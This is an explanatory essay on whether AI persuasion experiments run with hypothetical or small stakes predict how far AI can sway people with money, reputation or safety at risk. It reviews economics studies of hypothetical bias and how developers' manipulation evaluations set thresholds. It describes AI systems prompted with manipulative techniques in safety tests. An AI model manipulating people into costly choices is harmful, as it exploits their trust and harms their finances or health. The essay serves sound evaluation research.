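# Real versus hypothetical stakes for the people being persuaded in AI persuasion experiments

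## What is at stake for the person being persuaded

In AI persuasion experiments, an AI system tries to change what people think or do, and researchers measure how far it succeeds. Most use written conversation over the internet. A typical participant reads a policy proposal, rates his agreement with it at 40 out of 100, chats with an AI for fifteen minutes, and then rates his agreement at 55. It makes no difference to him whether he was right to change his rating, and he gets the same pay as if he had left it at 40.

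Now take a woman who asks a chatbot what to do with her savings and then moves them into the fund it recommended. If the advice was bad, she is poorer. She and the man both changed their views after a conversation, but only she could lose anything by it. Results from people in his position may therefore not predict what happens to people in hers. Persuasion might work just as well when the listener's own money, reputation or safety depends on the answer, but there are serious arguments that it would work less well, and others that it would work better.

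### How a persuasion experiment works

The target is the person whose opinion or behaviour the persuader, an AI system or another human, tries to change. Researchers ask for the target's opinion before and after the persuader makes its case. Because people's answers shift slightly between two askings even without persuasion, researchers also put the same questions to a control group that doesn't meet the persuader. They assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups are alike on average at the start. The persuasion effect is the difference in the outcome between the two groups.

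The effect that a persuasion experiment measures depends on what its control group does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, gave its control group flip cards with short written arguments for one side. Comparison with a neutral chat measures the whole effect of the persuasion, while comparison with flip cards measures only what a conversation with the AI adds to reading one-sided arguments, which will usually be less.

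Researchers report the effect in one of two units. Suppose that 20% of the control group sign a petition, and 25% of the people who talked to the AI. The effect is 5 percentage points (pp). The other unit, the odds ratio, compares odds instead of percentages, where the odds are the share of people who did the thing divided by the share who did not:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

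Here p₁ is the share among people who met the persuader and p₀ is the share in the control group. For the petition, the odds ratio is (0.25 / 0.75) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80), or about 1.33. A value of 1 means no effect. The odds ratio alone doesn't show how many people changed, because that also depends on the share in the control group. With an odds ratio of 3.6, a share of 25% rises to about 55%, a gain of 30 pp, but a share of 2% rises only to about 7%.

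Hackenburg and colleagues use percentage points for the shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of 5 pp could mean that everybody moved by five points or that one person in ten moved by fifty, so it does not show that five more people in every hundred changed sides. If everybody moved by five points, quite possibly nobody would act any differently.

### Hypothetical, ostensible and real stakes

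A hypothetical choice is one that the target states but nobody carries out. For example, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to divide an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one.

A real stake is something the person being persuaded gains or loses through their choice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of 97 studies of people making decisions with the help of AI, cites a study that paid participants $1 for taking part and up to another $1 for accurate forecasts, so they earned less if they forecast badly.

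An ostensible stake lies between real and hypothetical stakes. The target is meant to believe it is real, but the experimenters never carry it out. Akbulut and colleagues invented a civic non-profit and told their British participants that they could donate some or all of a £3 bonus to it. An ostensible stake should affect the target just as a real one would, provided the target believes in it. But participants who take online studies for money may not believe it, especially since some have taken many such studies.

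A choice is incentive-compatible if the target does best by choosing what he or she really prefers or believes. For example, a researcher who wants to know what a mug is worth to somebody can ask for the highest price he would pay and then draw a price at random. He buys the mug at the drawn price if it is no higher than the one he named. If he names too much, he may pay more than the mug is worth to him, and if he names too little, he may miss a bargain, so he should tell the truth. Incentive compatibility depends on the rules rather than the amount at stake, so a choice about fifty pence can have it even when a choice about a house does not. Akbulut and colleagues are therefore consistent when they describe their study as incentive-compatible and add, in the same sentence, that it involves no real-world harm.

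Kaur and colleagues reviewed studies of decision-making, and among the 88 papers in which they found a description of the pay, more than two in five mentioned a flat payment and no bonus. They also point out that when studies recruit through platforms where everyone comes to earn money, the payment can become the main motive instead of whatever is supposed to be at stake in the decision. Persuasion researchers recruit on the same kind of platform, so the worry seems to apply equally to their studies.

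### A scale of stakes

It helps to lay out what a target can lose, from nothing at all up to things that no experimenter could put at risk.

| What the target does | Example | What a mistake costs the target |
|---|---|---|
| States an opinion | Moves a slider from 40 to 55 | Nothing |
| Gives a signature | Signs a petition | A minute, or some standing if the name is public |
| Donates a bonus | Gives a charity part of £3 promised by the experimenter | Up to £3 |
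| Answers for an accuracy bonus | Picks an answer after hearing advice, with $1 for the correct one | The $1 |
| Uses his or her own money | Moves savings, pays an invoice | Anything up to all of it |
| Risks reputation | Vouches in public for a claim | Trust, clients, perhaps a job |
| Risks safety | Stops taking a medicine | Health or life |

The order of the rows is rough, since signing an unpopular petition in a small town may well do a person more harm than losing three pounds. The petition in the Akbulut and colleagues study was anonymous, which keeps it near the top of the table, where almost nothing is at stake. Experiments mostly can't test the last three rows because, as the same researchers put it, inducing real harm in human subjects is not defensible. Evidence about heavy losses therefore has to come largely from outside the laboratory, where it is harder to find a proper control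 group.

Several things change at once down the table, so the effect of one can easily be mistaken for the effect of another. The most obvious is the size of the loss. Savings of £3,000 are a thousand times larger than a £3 bonus, and an effect found with £3 at stake may not hold with £3,000.

The source of the donated money may also matter. A bonus from the experimenter is a windfall that the target did not have that morning and has made no plans for, while savings are money the target earned, kept, and probably meant for something. If people give away a windfall more easily, a donation experiment will overstate their willingness to give from their savings.

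The direction of the stake gets less attention than the other two and may matter more. When an AI talks someone into donating, that person is certain to lose money, so self-interest works against the persuader. In an investment task, self-interest favours the persuader, because following the advice is supposed to pay. Akbulut and colleagues used both kinds in one study. Their policy task ended with the donation, while their finance task let people put a £1 bonus into the strategy they had settled on, with a supposed chance that it would double, stay the same or halve. With an accuracy bonus, following the persuader pays if the advice is good and costs money if it is bad, so the target has to work out which it is. Raising the stakes can therefore give people a reason to refuse (a bigger donation), to agree (a bigger promised return) or to check first (a bigger possible loss). This may limit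 what a charity experiment can show about investment fraud, where the victim is promised a gain.

### The persuader's stakes are a separate matter

Papers on AI persuasion often mention high stakes or strong incentives, but these may apply to the persuader rather than the person being persuaded. For one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to compete with AI systems at changing people's views on British policy. The four most persuasive debaters could win prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their effect relative to the AI's. These bonuses averaged about £159 per debater. The people being persuaded rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and risked nothing by changing their rating.

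The prizes were meant to make the contest with AI fair by giving the human persuaders a reason to try. But rewarding persuaders doesn't test whether targets with something to lose would have been persuaded. Only the last of the four experiments raised the stakes for the targets, by using real-money donations to Save the Children.

The phrase can also describe the subject of the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues rightly call public policy, finance and health high-stakes domains, since bad advice can ruin people's finances or health. But people can discuss these subjects without having anything at stake themselves. Participants believed they could lose only £3 in the British policy task and £1 in the finance task, and the supplements in the health task did not exist.

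### Why the answer matters for safety reports

This dispute about method matters outside the journals because AI developers now use experiments of this kind to decide whether their models are safe to release. Google DeepMind's protocols for severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, are built around Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could, without further safeguards, contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added such a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, of April 2026, still includes it among the misuse levels. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation, alongside its assessments of weapons and cyberattack capabilities.

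A Gemini model would reach the level of manipulative ability that Google DeepMind tests for if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro in an experiment with 610 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 421 of them were in the condition where the AI was told to persuade and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read flashcards. The researchers measured belief with a numerical rating, and behaviour by whether people were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. They concluded that the model had some ability to influence people, but had not reached the level or come near the alert threshold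 that the company sets below it as a warning.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls these evaluations the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the highest odds ratio against the non-AI baseline is 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. It comes from the measures of belief change, the first row of the table above. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, again includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. In a passage from the report's summary, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company lists the thresholds it cannot rule out the model approaching. These concern cyberattacks, biological information, and stealth and situational awareness, but not manipulation.

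The company sets its threshold at high-stakes contexts but measures persuasion with sliders, petitions and small donations. It acknowledges that the method is new, and describes both the threshold and its assessment of the risk as exploratory. But its verdict on each model depends on an unstated assumption about how results at small stakes translate to large ones. If that assumption overestimates how persuasive a model is at high stakes, the company is more cautious than it needs to be, and if it underestimates this, a model could pass the test and still be able to persuade people to hand over their savings.

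There are three views on how low-stakes results apply when people have more to gain or lose. The first is that the results carry over, at least roughly, because people bring much the same beliefs and habits of reasoning to moving a survey slider as to making a bank transfer. The second is that they overstate persuasion, because agreeing with a chatbot is easy when it has no consequences, and people with something to lose will check, hesitate or refuse. The third is that they understate persuasion, because a participant with a small bonus has little reason to care, whereas a persuader can appeal to much stronger motives in someone who is frightened, needs help or hopes to get rich.

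## The case that hypothetical and small stakes are good enough

The first view, that low-stakes results carry over, is attractive in practice because real stakes are expensive. Giving each of the 10,101 participants in the Akbulut and colleagues study £300 to put at risk would have cost about £3 million. Even modest stakes shrink the sample a budget can cover. With £10,000, a researcher can pay 3,333 people £3 each for their time, or pay 303 people £3 each plus £30 to put at risk. Suppose that half of the participants meet the persuader and that about 20% of the control group sign a petition. The margin of error on the persuasion effect is then about 2.7 percentage points in the larger sample and 9 in the smaller one. An effect of 5 percentage points would be clear in the larger sample but hard to distinguish from chance in the smaller one.

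Large real stakes are worth paying for only if they change the results, and the case for hypothetical or small stakes is that they mostly don't. On this view, patient people also give patient answers in a questionnaire, and someone who can't see through a bad argument when unpaid still wouldn't if offered a month's pay. If that is right, researchers would learn more by spending their money on participants of different ages, incomes and countries. Economists have tested the idea by comparing paid with unpaid choices, and by raising the reward for a correct answer until it exceeded a month's income.

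### Choices with and without real money

Economists measure patience by offering people a sum now or a larger sum later. Somebody who finds £133 in a year just as good as £100 today has an annual discount rate of 0.33. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) gathered 927 estimates of this rate from 56 published studies, and just over half of the estimates came from hypothetical choices. The estimates varied enormously, but there was no systematic difference between real and hypothetical rewards. The setting and the participants mattered more. Laboratory experiments produced higher discount rates than field experiments, and students were less patient than mixed samples of the population. These results support the case for cheap tests, since they suggest that recruiting beyond the student body improves accuracy more than paying out on people's choices.

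The comparison is between different studies, though, and laboratory experiments tended to use both students and hypothetical rewards, so the effects of these features have to be separated statistically. Matousek and colleagues also found that people were less patient about health than about money. Even if payment makes no difference to choices about money, those choices may be a poor guide to what people do about their health.

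A direct comparison of payment methods avoids the first of these problems. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, by Brañas-Garza, Jorrat, Espín and Sánchez (2023), reports one with 2,038 people in a Spanish laboratory, in the field in Nigeria and online in Britain. Participants worked down a list of choices between sooner and later payments. The researchers compared hypothetical choices with real ones, and with a lottery in which they paid one participant in ten. The three methods gave mostly the same results, and the researchers could rule out a difference from real payment of more than 0.18 standard deviations on any of their four measures. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.)

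An upper limit like this is more informative than a finding of no significant difference, because a small study can miss a real difference. Whether 0.18 is small enough depends on the purpose. On an opinion scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be 4.5 points, almost as large as a persuasion effect of 5 points.

The lottery result is also useful, since paying one person in ten lets a researcher offer ten times as much on the same budget. But it is less settled than the result for hypothetical pay. In a 2021 draft, Brañas-Garza and colleagues had concluded that hypothetical rewards were a good alternative to real ones but that probabilistic payments were not.

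For risk, the most thorough test is *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* (Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues, 2022). Its participants were 821 private investors from a large German bank, 244 professional investors and 415 students. In one of four tasks, they chose how much of €24 to put into a project that would return either two and a half times the investment or nothing, with equal odds. In the other three, they chose between lotteries, or between a lottery and a sure payment. Investors received, at random, either a flat €12 or €12 plus their winnings from one of the tasks. For students, all the amounts were a quarter as large.

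Real money made no significant difference in ten of twelve comparisons, which covered four tasks and three groups of people. The two exceptions came from a task with ten pairs of lotteries, in which students and professionals took slightly less risk when the money was real, by 0.27 standard deviations. People with real money at stake generally didn't take longer to decide either. Six months later, 213 of the students repeated the tasks under the other payment rule, and on average their choices were again much the same.

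Hackethal and colleagues had too few professionals to detect small differences reliably. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in that group. The stakes were also small, since an investor could win at most €60 and the private investors reported an average household income of more than €4,200 a month. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to low and moderate stakes. That conclusion may be enough to justify replacing a £3 bonus with a hypothetical one, but it doesn't show what people would do with their savings.

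*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists further null results, including a 2021 study of risk by Brañas-Garza and other co-authors, although older reviews found differences much more often. Some researchers already rely on the null results. *Effects of Risk and Time Preferences on Diet Quality*, a study in rural Madagascar, used hypothetical choices. It notes that field surveys often do so to save money and that the resulting risk preferences match those from real choices.

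### A month's income for a correct answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran their experiment in Nairobi so that they could afford to test large stakes. They gave 1,236 university students questions that people commonly get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), which is normal for a laboratory experiment. Others could earn 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was 108% of the median participant's monthly income. The researchers estimated that this was equivalent to $2,350 in American purchasing power. The students had good reason to believe the bonuses were real, because the instructions told them about the laboratory's strict rule against deceiving participants.

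Every student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different type with either the small ($1.30) or the large ($130) bonus. The researchers randomly assigned the bonus size by session, so the comparison between the two bonuses is a proper experiment. The comparison with unpaid questions is weaker, because those always came first.

The questions covered four errors. The first is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose that 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, that the test is positive for 80% of those who have it, and that it is also positive for 9.6% of those who don't. The probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is

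(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. Most people guess far too high. An easier version gave the same information as numbers of women, with a diagram.

The next error concerns contingent thinking, or working out what would follow if something were true. Students saw four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and had to choose which to turn over to test the claim that every card with an even number is green on the other side. The right choices are the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one, which can't disprove the claim. In an easier version with the same logic, students checked whether anyone in a bar was drinking underage.

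One question on intuitive reasoning was about a bat and a ball that cost 110 shillings together, with the bat costing 100 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

The last error is anchoring, in which an estimate shifts toward an irrelevant number. Each student used the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth to produce a number close to either 20 or 80. They then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and gave their own estimate.

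The large bonus did make the students try harder. They spent 39% longer (about 72 seconds) on each question than students with the small bonus. The increase ranged from 24% on anchoring questions to 52% on the easier base-rate questions. Students with the small bonus spent almost no more time than students with no bonus.

The extra time improved their answers only a little. The table shows the share of correct answers, calculated from Enke and colleagues' regression estimates. The last column shows the largest improvement from the small bonus to the large one that is consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

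| Question | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive reasoning | 34% | 38% | 48% | 18 pp |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 11% | 11% | 8% | 4 pp |
| Base rates, as numbers of people | 25% | 25% | 33% | 18 pp |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% | 3 pp |
| Cards with drinks and ages | 53% | 59% | 62% | 14 pp |

Only the gain in intuitive reasoning, about 10 percentage points, was statistically significant. Students with the large bonus did slightly worse on the harder versions of the base-rate and card questions, but that difference could be due to chance.

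In the anchoring test, each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 points with the large one. Two students with anchors of 20 and 80 would therefore give estimates about 30 points apart on average with either bonus. The results are uncertain enough that the large bonus could have moderately reduced anchoring, but not nearly uncertain enough that it could have eliminated it.

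Before publishing, the researchers asked 45 academics and 23 Harvard students with training in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus, and by another 25% with the large one. Even specialists evidently often believe that people get things right once enough money is involved, and here they were mostly wrong. Enke and colleagues think the difficulty is often conceptual. Students in the experiment who spent an extra minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it, which suggests they needed a different way of looking at it more than extra time.

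### From an anchor to a persuader

Of the four errors, anchoring is the most like social influence, because people's answers move towards something they have been shown. The students had made the anchor themselves from a phone number, so they had every reason to ignore it, but the prospect of a month's income didn't help them do so. A skilled persuader has much better material, including relevant facts, plausible falsehoods and an answer to each objection. If very large stakes don't stop people being swayed by a number they know is arbitrary, such stakes may not stop them being swayed by a persuader either. A test without stakes would then be a roughly accurate measure of how far an AI could sway someone with a great deal to lose.

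The students' confidence adds some weight to this argument, because people who are sure they are right have little reason to check their answers, however much money depends on it. The students rated their confidence at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, for both the card questions and the intuitive reasoning questions, although they got many of them wrong. Their ratings hardly changed with the size of the bonus.

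But Enke and colleagues' results concern mistakes about questions with a correct answer, so they have little bearing on how much of a bonus people will let an AI talk them into giving away. People answer those questions alone, and when something irrelevant sways them, such as their own phone number, there is no motive behind it to question. Someone with savings at stake may well ask what a persuader stands to gain. People can also refuse a persuader without finding the flaw in the argument, whereas nobody gets the breast cancer question right by refusing to answer it. High stakes could make people more cautious even if they don't make them better at reasoning. Enke and colleagues themselves note that behaviour in bargaining games often changes dramatically when stakes rise.

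Stakes probably help more when a mistake is easy to catch. The intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball question takes seconds to disprove, because if the ball costs 10 and the bat costs 100 more, the total is 120. The large bonus clearly helped on this type of question, but it didn't help on the base-rate question, which requires a method that most people don't have. Some persuasion is also easy to check. If a chatbot falsely claims that a fund has a licence, a quick look at the regulator's website will expose the lie, and people with their savings at stake are more likely to check. A misleading account of the fund's risks, built from true figures, is more like the base-rate question. Tests without stakes may therefore overstate what an AI can achieve with crude lies but be about right for skilful misdirection.

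The students also had to use their extra time alone in a laboratory session, and an extra minute of thinking did almost nothing for them. A woman deciding whether to move her savings can wait a week and ask her bank or her sister, and a short call to someone who understands investments could save her a great deal of money. High stakes might protect people mainly by leading them to seek advice, an effect that can't be measured in an experiment on solitary reasoning. But this would work only for people who felt some doubt, and the students' confidence suggests that many would feel none.

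The large bonus also put less at stake than its size suggests. Students who answered wrongly missed out on a month's income, but they lost none of their own money and still received their 450-shilling fee for turning up.

The studies of patience and risk are also limited as evidence about persuasion. None of them included a persuader, and, as Fitzgerald objects, equal averages with and without stakes do not imply equal effects of an intervention. Their tasks were also easy, such as choosing between £100 now and £133 in a year, whereas following an argument and checking its claims is tiring. *Real Incentives Really Matter* (2026) tested effort directly with a decoding task. People did slightly more work for hypothetical performance pay than when such pay wasn't mentioned, but far less than for real pay, even when the researchers hugely inflated the imaginary sums. If resisting a persuader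 takes effort, then people investing an imaginary £1,000 may put up less resistance than they would with £1,000 of their own.

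## The case that costless tests overstate persuasion

A costless test might make a persuader look better than it is because participants make little effort to resist. A simpler reason is that agreeing has no consequences for them. Suppose the man who moved his slider from 40 to 55 had been discussing a higher tax on petrol. The AI politely answered each of his objections, and he could probably guess that the researcher wanted to know whether it had persuaded him. Moving the slider was a friendly way to end the conversation, and it made him look open-minded. If the move had added £50 to his own tax bill, he might have stayed at 40.

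Some people who agree in a hypothetical test would withdraw their agreement if it meant giving something up. They agree out of politeness, because they have guessed what the researcher hopes to find, or because they want to look generous. According to the view that hypothetical tests overstate persuasion, real stakes remove these answers and leave only agreement from people whose minds the persuader has changed.

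### How economists came to insist on payment

In 1942, long before anyone tested chatbots, the economists Wallis and Friedman criticised experiments that gave people menus of hypothetical choices. Fitzgerald credits this critique with prompting leading experimenters to attach real consequences to choices, and by the end of the 1950s most experimental economists did so. Many experiments of the time had no treatment or control group. They only measured a preference, such as which bundles of goods a person found equally attractive, so researchers couldn't correct for people who didn't mean what they said.

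In trading experiments run by Vernon Smith, one of the founders of experimental economics, prices settled sharply at the level theory predicts only when he paid the traders. This convinced him that payment matters. In a 1976 article quoted in Camerer and Hogarth's *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), Smith accepted that people can work for imaginary profits in simple tasks, but warned that such profits are "likely to be weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". Economists took from him the rule that a payoff must be large enough to outweigh whatever else the participant cares about.

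One of those other concerns is boredom. In one kind of experiment, people repeatedly guess whether a red or a green light will come on. If red comes on 60% of the time, always guessing red is right 60% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 60% of the trials, so they are right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their guesses because the task is boring. When the pay goes up, they put up with more boredom and choose red more often. A participant who has just spent fifteen minutes on one topic may likewise find it more interesting to move the slider than to leave it alone.

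Payment by results became almost mandatory in economics experiments. Camerer and Hogarth found no experiment without it in the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997. They thought this requirement was too strict. They proposed requiring payment when earlier work on a similar task shows that it matters, and running the experiment both with and without payment when earlier work is mixed. By that standard, persuasion researchers should test people with and without a stake, because the evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed.

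### Effort, skill and the task

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn from their answers. They concluded that the effect of payment depends on whether it makes people try harder, whether people have the skill to use the extra effort, and whether more effort improves results on the task.

An experiment by Libby and Lipe (1992) shows that the effect of paying for performance depends on the task. Participants studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered and could win a $5 bonus. Those paid by the item worked about three minutes longer and recalled more items from memory (12.0 versus 9.8). They did hardly any better at picking out the right items from a list (16.3 versus 15.8).

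Payment can even make people do worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to use students' grades to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Someone with savings at stake might similarly abandon a good rule, such as never investing on a stranger's advice.

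So the evidence on effort only partly supports the second view. A stake will protect people who could find the flaw in an argument if they tried, but the results with the large bonus in Nairobi showed that people often can't. Still, people in a costless test don't make even the effort they are capable of. *Real Incentives Really Matter* found that imaginary pay was a poor substitute for real pay across experiments that varied both the flat fee and the rate for each piece of work. A higher flat fee made people work harder overall and respond more to imaginary pay, but getting the effort through real performance pay cost far less.

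That result complicates the common practice of paying participants in persuasion studies a flat fee. People who work harder for an imaginary reward because they were paid well may be returning a favour. In a persuasion study, they could do this by weighing the arguments carefully or by agreeing with them, and a higher fee might encourage either.

### Wanting to look good

Payment can also change behaviour without making anyone think harder. When nothing is at stake, people are free to look generous or bold, or to give the answer they think the experimenter wants. If their pay depends on their choices, they can lose money by doing so. Camerer and Hogarth regard this effect as fundamentally different from an increase in effort.

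Their clearest examples come from dictator games, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. People usually keep substantially more when the money is real. In an experiment by Ceccato and colleagues (2018), which Fitzgerald reanalysed, people splitting €5 gave away over nine percentage points more (about 45 cents) when the choice was hypothetical. Camerer and Hogarth also found that people usually took less risk when they had to play the gambles they chose, although the more recent study of German investors mostly found no such difference.

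The gap was much larger in a shopping experiment by Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995), which asked people whether they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator. 31% said yes when the question was hypothetical, but only 9% bought when they had to pay.

Politeness is a better argument for the second view than effort is. A person doesn't need any skill at reasoning to notice that saying yes will cost £50. Politeness also helps explain why so many recent studies of patience found no difference between real and hypothetical choices. Preferring £133 next year to £100 today doesn't make anyone look kinder, so people have no polite answer to give when the choice is hypothetical. In most persuasion studies, by contrast, somebody plainly wants the target to agree, so agreeing can be the polite answer.

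How often payment changes behaviour depends on how one counts. Fitzgerald identified 36 of the 74 studies as comparing hypothetical with real payoffs, and in 26 of those (72%) the typical answer differed on at least one outcome. Camerer and Hogarth's own summary is that payment most often had no effect on average performance. Both can be true because performance means how well people do a task, while Fitzgerald counted a shift in any outcome. He also left out studies that only raised an existing payment, and Camerer and Hogarth had noticed that going from nothing to a small payment changed behaviour more often than going from a small payment to a large one.

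Camerer and Hogarth relied partly on studies they happened to know, though, so the 72% figure isn't an estimate of how often stakes matter in general. They said readers were free to treat the review as an informed essay or a set of conjectures.

### How far people overstate what they would pay

The largest body of evidence on cheap yeses comes from valuation studies. These ask people what they would pay for something, often something without a market price, such as protecting a stretch of coast. Researchers compare the amount that people state with the amount they pay when the offer is real. Economists call the difference hypothetical bias, and they often express it as a ratio:

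ratio = amount stated ÷ amount paid

A ratio of 1.35 means that people overstate by 35%. If they say £10, they pay about £7.40.

Fitzgerald quotes estimates of the overstatement that range from 35% to 200%. The lower figure comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which combined 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual values from 28 studies. The median ratio was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60, an overstatement of 160%. Most of the ratios were modest and a few were very large. The largest, 25, raises the mean from about 2.3 to 2.6 but hardly affects the median. Much of the disagreement about the size of the bias therefore comes from quoting different averages.

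The 200% figure, which means that people state three times what they pay, is harder to trace. Fitzgerald credits it to a 2001 article by List, but that article's title describes sports card auctions, not a meta-analysis. The figure matches the upper end of what Murphy and colleagues describe as the common belief, that people overstate by a factor of two or three.

The estimates also differ because researchers include different studies. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both stated and paid amounts, but used fewer than half. They required each study to ask for the two amounts in the same way, since a change in method can change people's answers by itself. An earlier meta-analysis whose data they checked included two estimates of how much money people would accept to give something up. Both came from the same study and were at least 17 times the average of the other estimates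 of that kind. The study used an auction for the real amounts and an open question for the hypothetical ones, so the gap may partly reflect people's wish to let others pay.

Later meta-analyses haven't settled on one figure either. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* finds an average of only 21%, with larger gaps for expensive and specialised products. That makes sense, because people have experience paying for everyday goods like shampoo but almost none paying for something like a stretch of coast. Persuasion experiments about public policy probably also ask people to make choices they have little experience with.

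The direction of the bias is more certain than its size. Fitzgerald reports that only two of the 35 valuation studies in a 2008 review by Harrison and Rutström found no difference between real and hypothetical stakes, though the difference was statistically significant in just 16.

Murphy and colleagues' main conclusion is that the ratio of stated to actual payments rises with the amount stated. Their simplest model predicts that people who state $7.18 on average will pay $3.89, a ratio of 1.84, and that people who state $26.55 will pay $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. If the pattern continues at larger sums, an imaginary investment of £1,000 is a worse guide to behaviour than an imaginary donation of £3. But the pattern may be partly an artefact, since groups that exaggerate more will state larger amounts. The predictions also vary with the model, and elsewhere in the paper the predicted ratio is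 about 1 for a stated $10 and 2 for $32.50.

### Answers meant to please the researcher

These ratios don't show why people overstate. Camerer and Hogarth think people in the shopping experiment said they intended to buy in order to please the experimenter. If that explains the whole gap between 31% and 9%, the wish to please added 22 percentage points and more than tripled the apparent demand. Fitzgerald's reanalysis of a strawberry yogurt experiment by Fang and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap, with people 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt when they didn't have to pay for it.

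But some of those people may have imagined enjoying a juicer without considering what else they could do with the money. They would then have been forecasting carelessly, not trying to please the researcher, so 22 points is closer to an upper limit for researcher-pleasing in that experiment than to an estimate of it. Voting is a slightly clearer case. People overstate how likely they are to vote, which could be a bad forecast, but Camerer and Hogarth note that people also overreport having voted. A wish to look like a good citizen explains that more easily, though poor memory may play a part.

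Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the participants which answer the researchers hope for, or by paying that half to give it. If answers barely changed, participants' guesses about what the researchers want could not be distorting the results much. A large change would show how far participants could distort a result if they were willing to. Comparing real and hypothetical purchases can't separate the explanations, because having to pay discourages both people who answer out of politeness and people who answer carelessly.

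Murphy and colleagues found more overstatement when people answered in a group setting, such as a classroom or a church hall, than when they answered by post or telephone. The wish to make a good impression could explain this, but most of the groups were students, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the setting or the students were responsible. Participants in AI persuasion studies usually sit alone at a screen and never meet the researcher, so they may feel less pressure to please than people answering in a group.

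### What a polite control group cancels

All these figures concern the average answer, but a persuasion effect is a difference from a control group, and people in the control group can be polite too. Hypothetical bias in the average is the change in people's average answer when nothing is at stake, while hypothetical bias in the effect is the change in the difference between the treatment and control groups. Fitzgerald shows that the first can be large while the second is zero.

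A simple model shows what the second view needs. Let s be the share of people who would say yes even at a price, and let q be the share of everyone else who say yes when it is free. In a costless test, the total share who say yes is

s + q(1 − s)

Suppose s is 20% in the control group and the persuader raises it to 25%, so the effect at a price is 5 percentage points. The table uses invented numbers to show what a costless test would find.

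| Group | Yes at a price (s) | Cheap yes among the rest (q) | Yes in a costless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Persuader leaves cheap agreement unchanged | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| Persuader also raises cheap agreement | 25% | 40% | 55% |

If the persuader doesn't change the share of unconvinced people who say yes out of politeness (q), the costless test finds an effect of about 4 points, slightly less than the true 5, because some of the people the persuader convinced would have said yes anyway. If the persuader also raises q from 25% to 40%, the test finds an effect of 15 points, three times the true effect. With these numbers, the test overstates the effect once q passes about 27%, so the second view requires only a small increase in q.

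When answers cost nothing, participants' wish to please probably inflates measured persuasion. Someone who has just heard an AI argue for a petrol tax knows which answer would count as a success. Someone in a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, may be just as eager to please but doesn't know which way to move the slider, so the control group can't cancel the bias. The flip cards that Akbulut and colleagues used should cancel more of it, because they also argue for one side and so give the same hint. But people may feel less need to be polite after reading a card than after an AI has spent fifteen minutes answering their objections.

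When answers have no consequences, a test can also understate persuasion. Some people resent a sales pitch and can move the slider down in protest, and others may do the same to look independent. If an AI annoys as many people as it charms, insincere refusals could offset insincere agreement, and the measured effect might be about right by accident.

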